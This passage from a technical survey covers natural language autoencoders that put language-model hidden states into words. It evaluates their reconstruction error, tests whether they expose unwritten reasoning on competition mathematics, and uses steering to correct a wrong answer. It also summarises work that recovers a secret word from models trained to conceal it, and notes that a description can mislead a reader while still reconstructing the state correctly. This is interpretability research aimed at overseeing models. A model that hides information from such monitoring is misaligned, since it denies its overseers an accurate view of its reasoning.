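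Squared error also does not measure how well a description conveys uncertainty. If several states fit the same description, the best single reconstruction is their average. If the possible states are −1 and +1, their average is 0, and reconstructing the state as 0 gives a mean squared error of 1. A bell-shaped spread with mean 0 and variance 1 gives the same best reconstruction and the same error, although the possible states are very different. If the two states lie in different stable regions, their average may also fall near the boundary between those regions, where the output changes abruptly.

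*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses Flow-NLA, which models the whole distribution of states that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, its descriptions were as useful for predicting behaviour as those of ordinary NLAs, and unsupported details increased less.

### Hidden reasoning on competition mathematics

Mathematics problems are a demanding test because changing one number can change the answer while leaving most of the hidden state the same. In 2026, researchers tested openly released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition problems. They told each model to answer without written reasoning and had the verbalizer describe the state just before the answer. They wanted to know whether the descriptions would reveal the solution method, the intermediate values and the answer.

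The first test was whether the reconstructions were precise enough to distinguish one problem from another. The baseline was a constant guess, the average direction of the states at that position. Over a range of problems, this guess was closer to the true state than the Qwen NLA's reconstruction. When only the price varied in a single problem about soup cans, it was closer than the reconstructions from all three NLAs.

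An NLA can do well on general text and still fail this test. Suppose its FVE on general text is 0.7, so its squared error is 0.3 of the overall variance. If versions of one problem typically differ from their own average by 0.2 of the overall standard deviation, their variance is only 0.04 of the overall variance. With the same squared error, the FVE within this group is 1 − 0.3/0.04, or −6.5.

The researchers concluded that reconstruction was too coarse to guarantee that descriptions track differences of this size, though they might still do so. Gemma's reconstructions clearly responded to the change in price, Llama's did so less clearly, and Qwen's hardly at all. A follow-up check found that much of Qwen's error on the wider set of problems was the same for every problem. This shared error shifts all the states together, so it doesn't change the differences between them. After correcting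 for it, more than three quarters of Qwen's reconstructions beat the constant guess.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the descriptions. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, and Gemma and Llama each answered 45 of them correctly.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
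| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions concerned the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. The verbalizer had seen neither the problem nor the answer, so it must have recovered a good deal from the state.

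Gemma itself may not have worked through those steps, because the verbalizer could have recovered the problem from the state and solved it on its own. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was about as good. The reconstruction score is therefore little evidence that the real descriptions contained more than someone could guess from the problem.

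Gemma was asked to find the smallest positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description of its hidden state mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number whose smallest member is 561. When the researchers edited out this mistake and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, Gemma answered 6. But across 65 promising problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, while a control that used an edit from another problem corrected 10, so almost any steering may sometimes be enough to move the model off a wrong answer.

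Some of the missing answers may not have been in the states the NLAs read, which came from about two thirds of the way through each model. In Gemma, a linear probe at that layer predicted the first token of the answer no better than always guessing "1", while a probe at the last layer was right about 80% of the time. The probes had little training data, so this is only tentative evidence that Gemma had not yet computed an answer by that layer.

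A small difference between two states could be easier to describe if the verbalizer receives the difference itself, because the features the states share cancel out. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models trained to conceal a secret word. Describing the difference between each altered model's states and the original's recovered the word for most of the models, and further training on differences improved the results. Retraining a model to hide a word may change its states more than changing a single number in a problem does, so the method could still fail on finer distinctions.

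### Scoring a reconstruction by its effect

Another remedy is to put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how the output changes. For a small error, the change is approximately J(ĥ − h), where h is the original state, ĥ is its reconstruction, and J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. Suppose the gain is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An error of 0.03 along the first changes the output by 0.3, while an error of 0.3 along the second changes it by only 0.03. A score based on distance rates the first error as better, though it changes the output ten times as much.

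End-to-end sparse autoencoders are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs from the original and reconstructed states. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, these autoencoders generally made larger reconstruction errors than ordinary ones but disturbed the output less. When Lee and Heimersheim moved states further along the directions of these errors, the divergence stayed low until the change reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. End-to-end training therefore seems to place errors where they have little effect on the output, like changes on a plateau.

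The same output can come from a different internal computation, so a second version of these autoencoders is also trained to match the states in later layers. In both versions, individual features affected the output no more strongly than those of ordinary autoencoders. A score based on effects is therefore not enough by itself to identify the features that matter most to the model's output.

How much a reconstruction appears to lose also depends on the measure. Researchers often report how much of a model's performance a reconstruction recovers, compared with removing the state altogether. If a model's loss is 2 with the original state, 13 without it, and 3 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction recovers 10/11, or 91%, of the lost performance. Yet the remaining increase of 1 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token only about 37% of the probability it gave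 with the original state. The loss also doesn't measure how the model divides probability among the other tokens, which the KL divergence includes.

A short test of a reconstructed state can miss the loss of information the network will use later. In Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, a reconstruction that kept only the top three bits would give the right output for three reads and could fail on the fourth. For a looped model, the test should therefore include all the remaining passes and, where possible, the tokens that follow.

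A description can be false even when the state rebuilt from it has exactly the right effect. For example, if the description says "marbles" where the original state represents apples, a reconstructor that has learned to turn "marbles" back into apples can still rebuild the state correctly, but a person reading the description is misled. An independent reconstructor could expose this, especially when tested on pairs of nearby states that lead to different answers. If each description is accurate enough to matter, the state rebuilt from it should lead to the same answer as the original.
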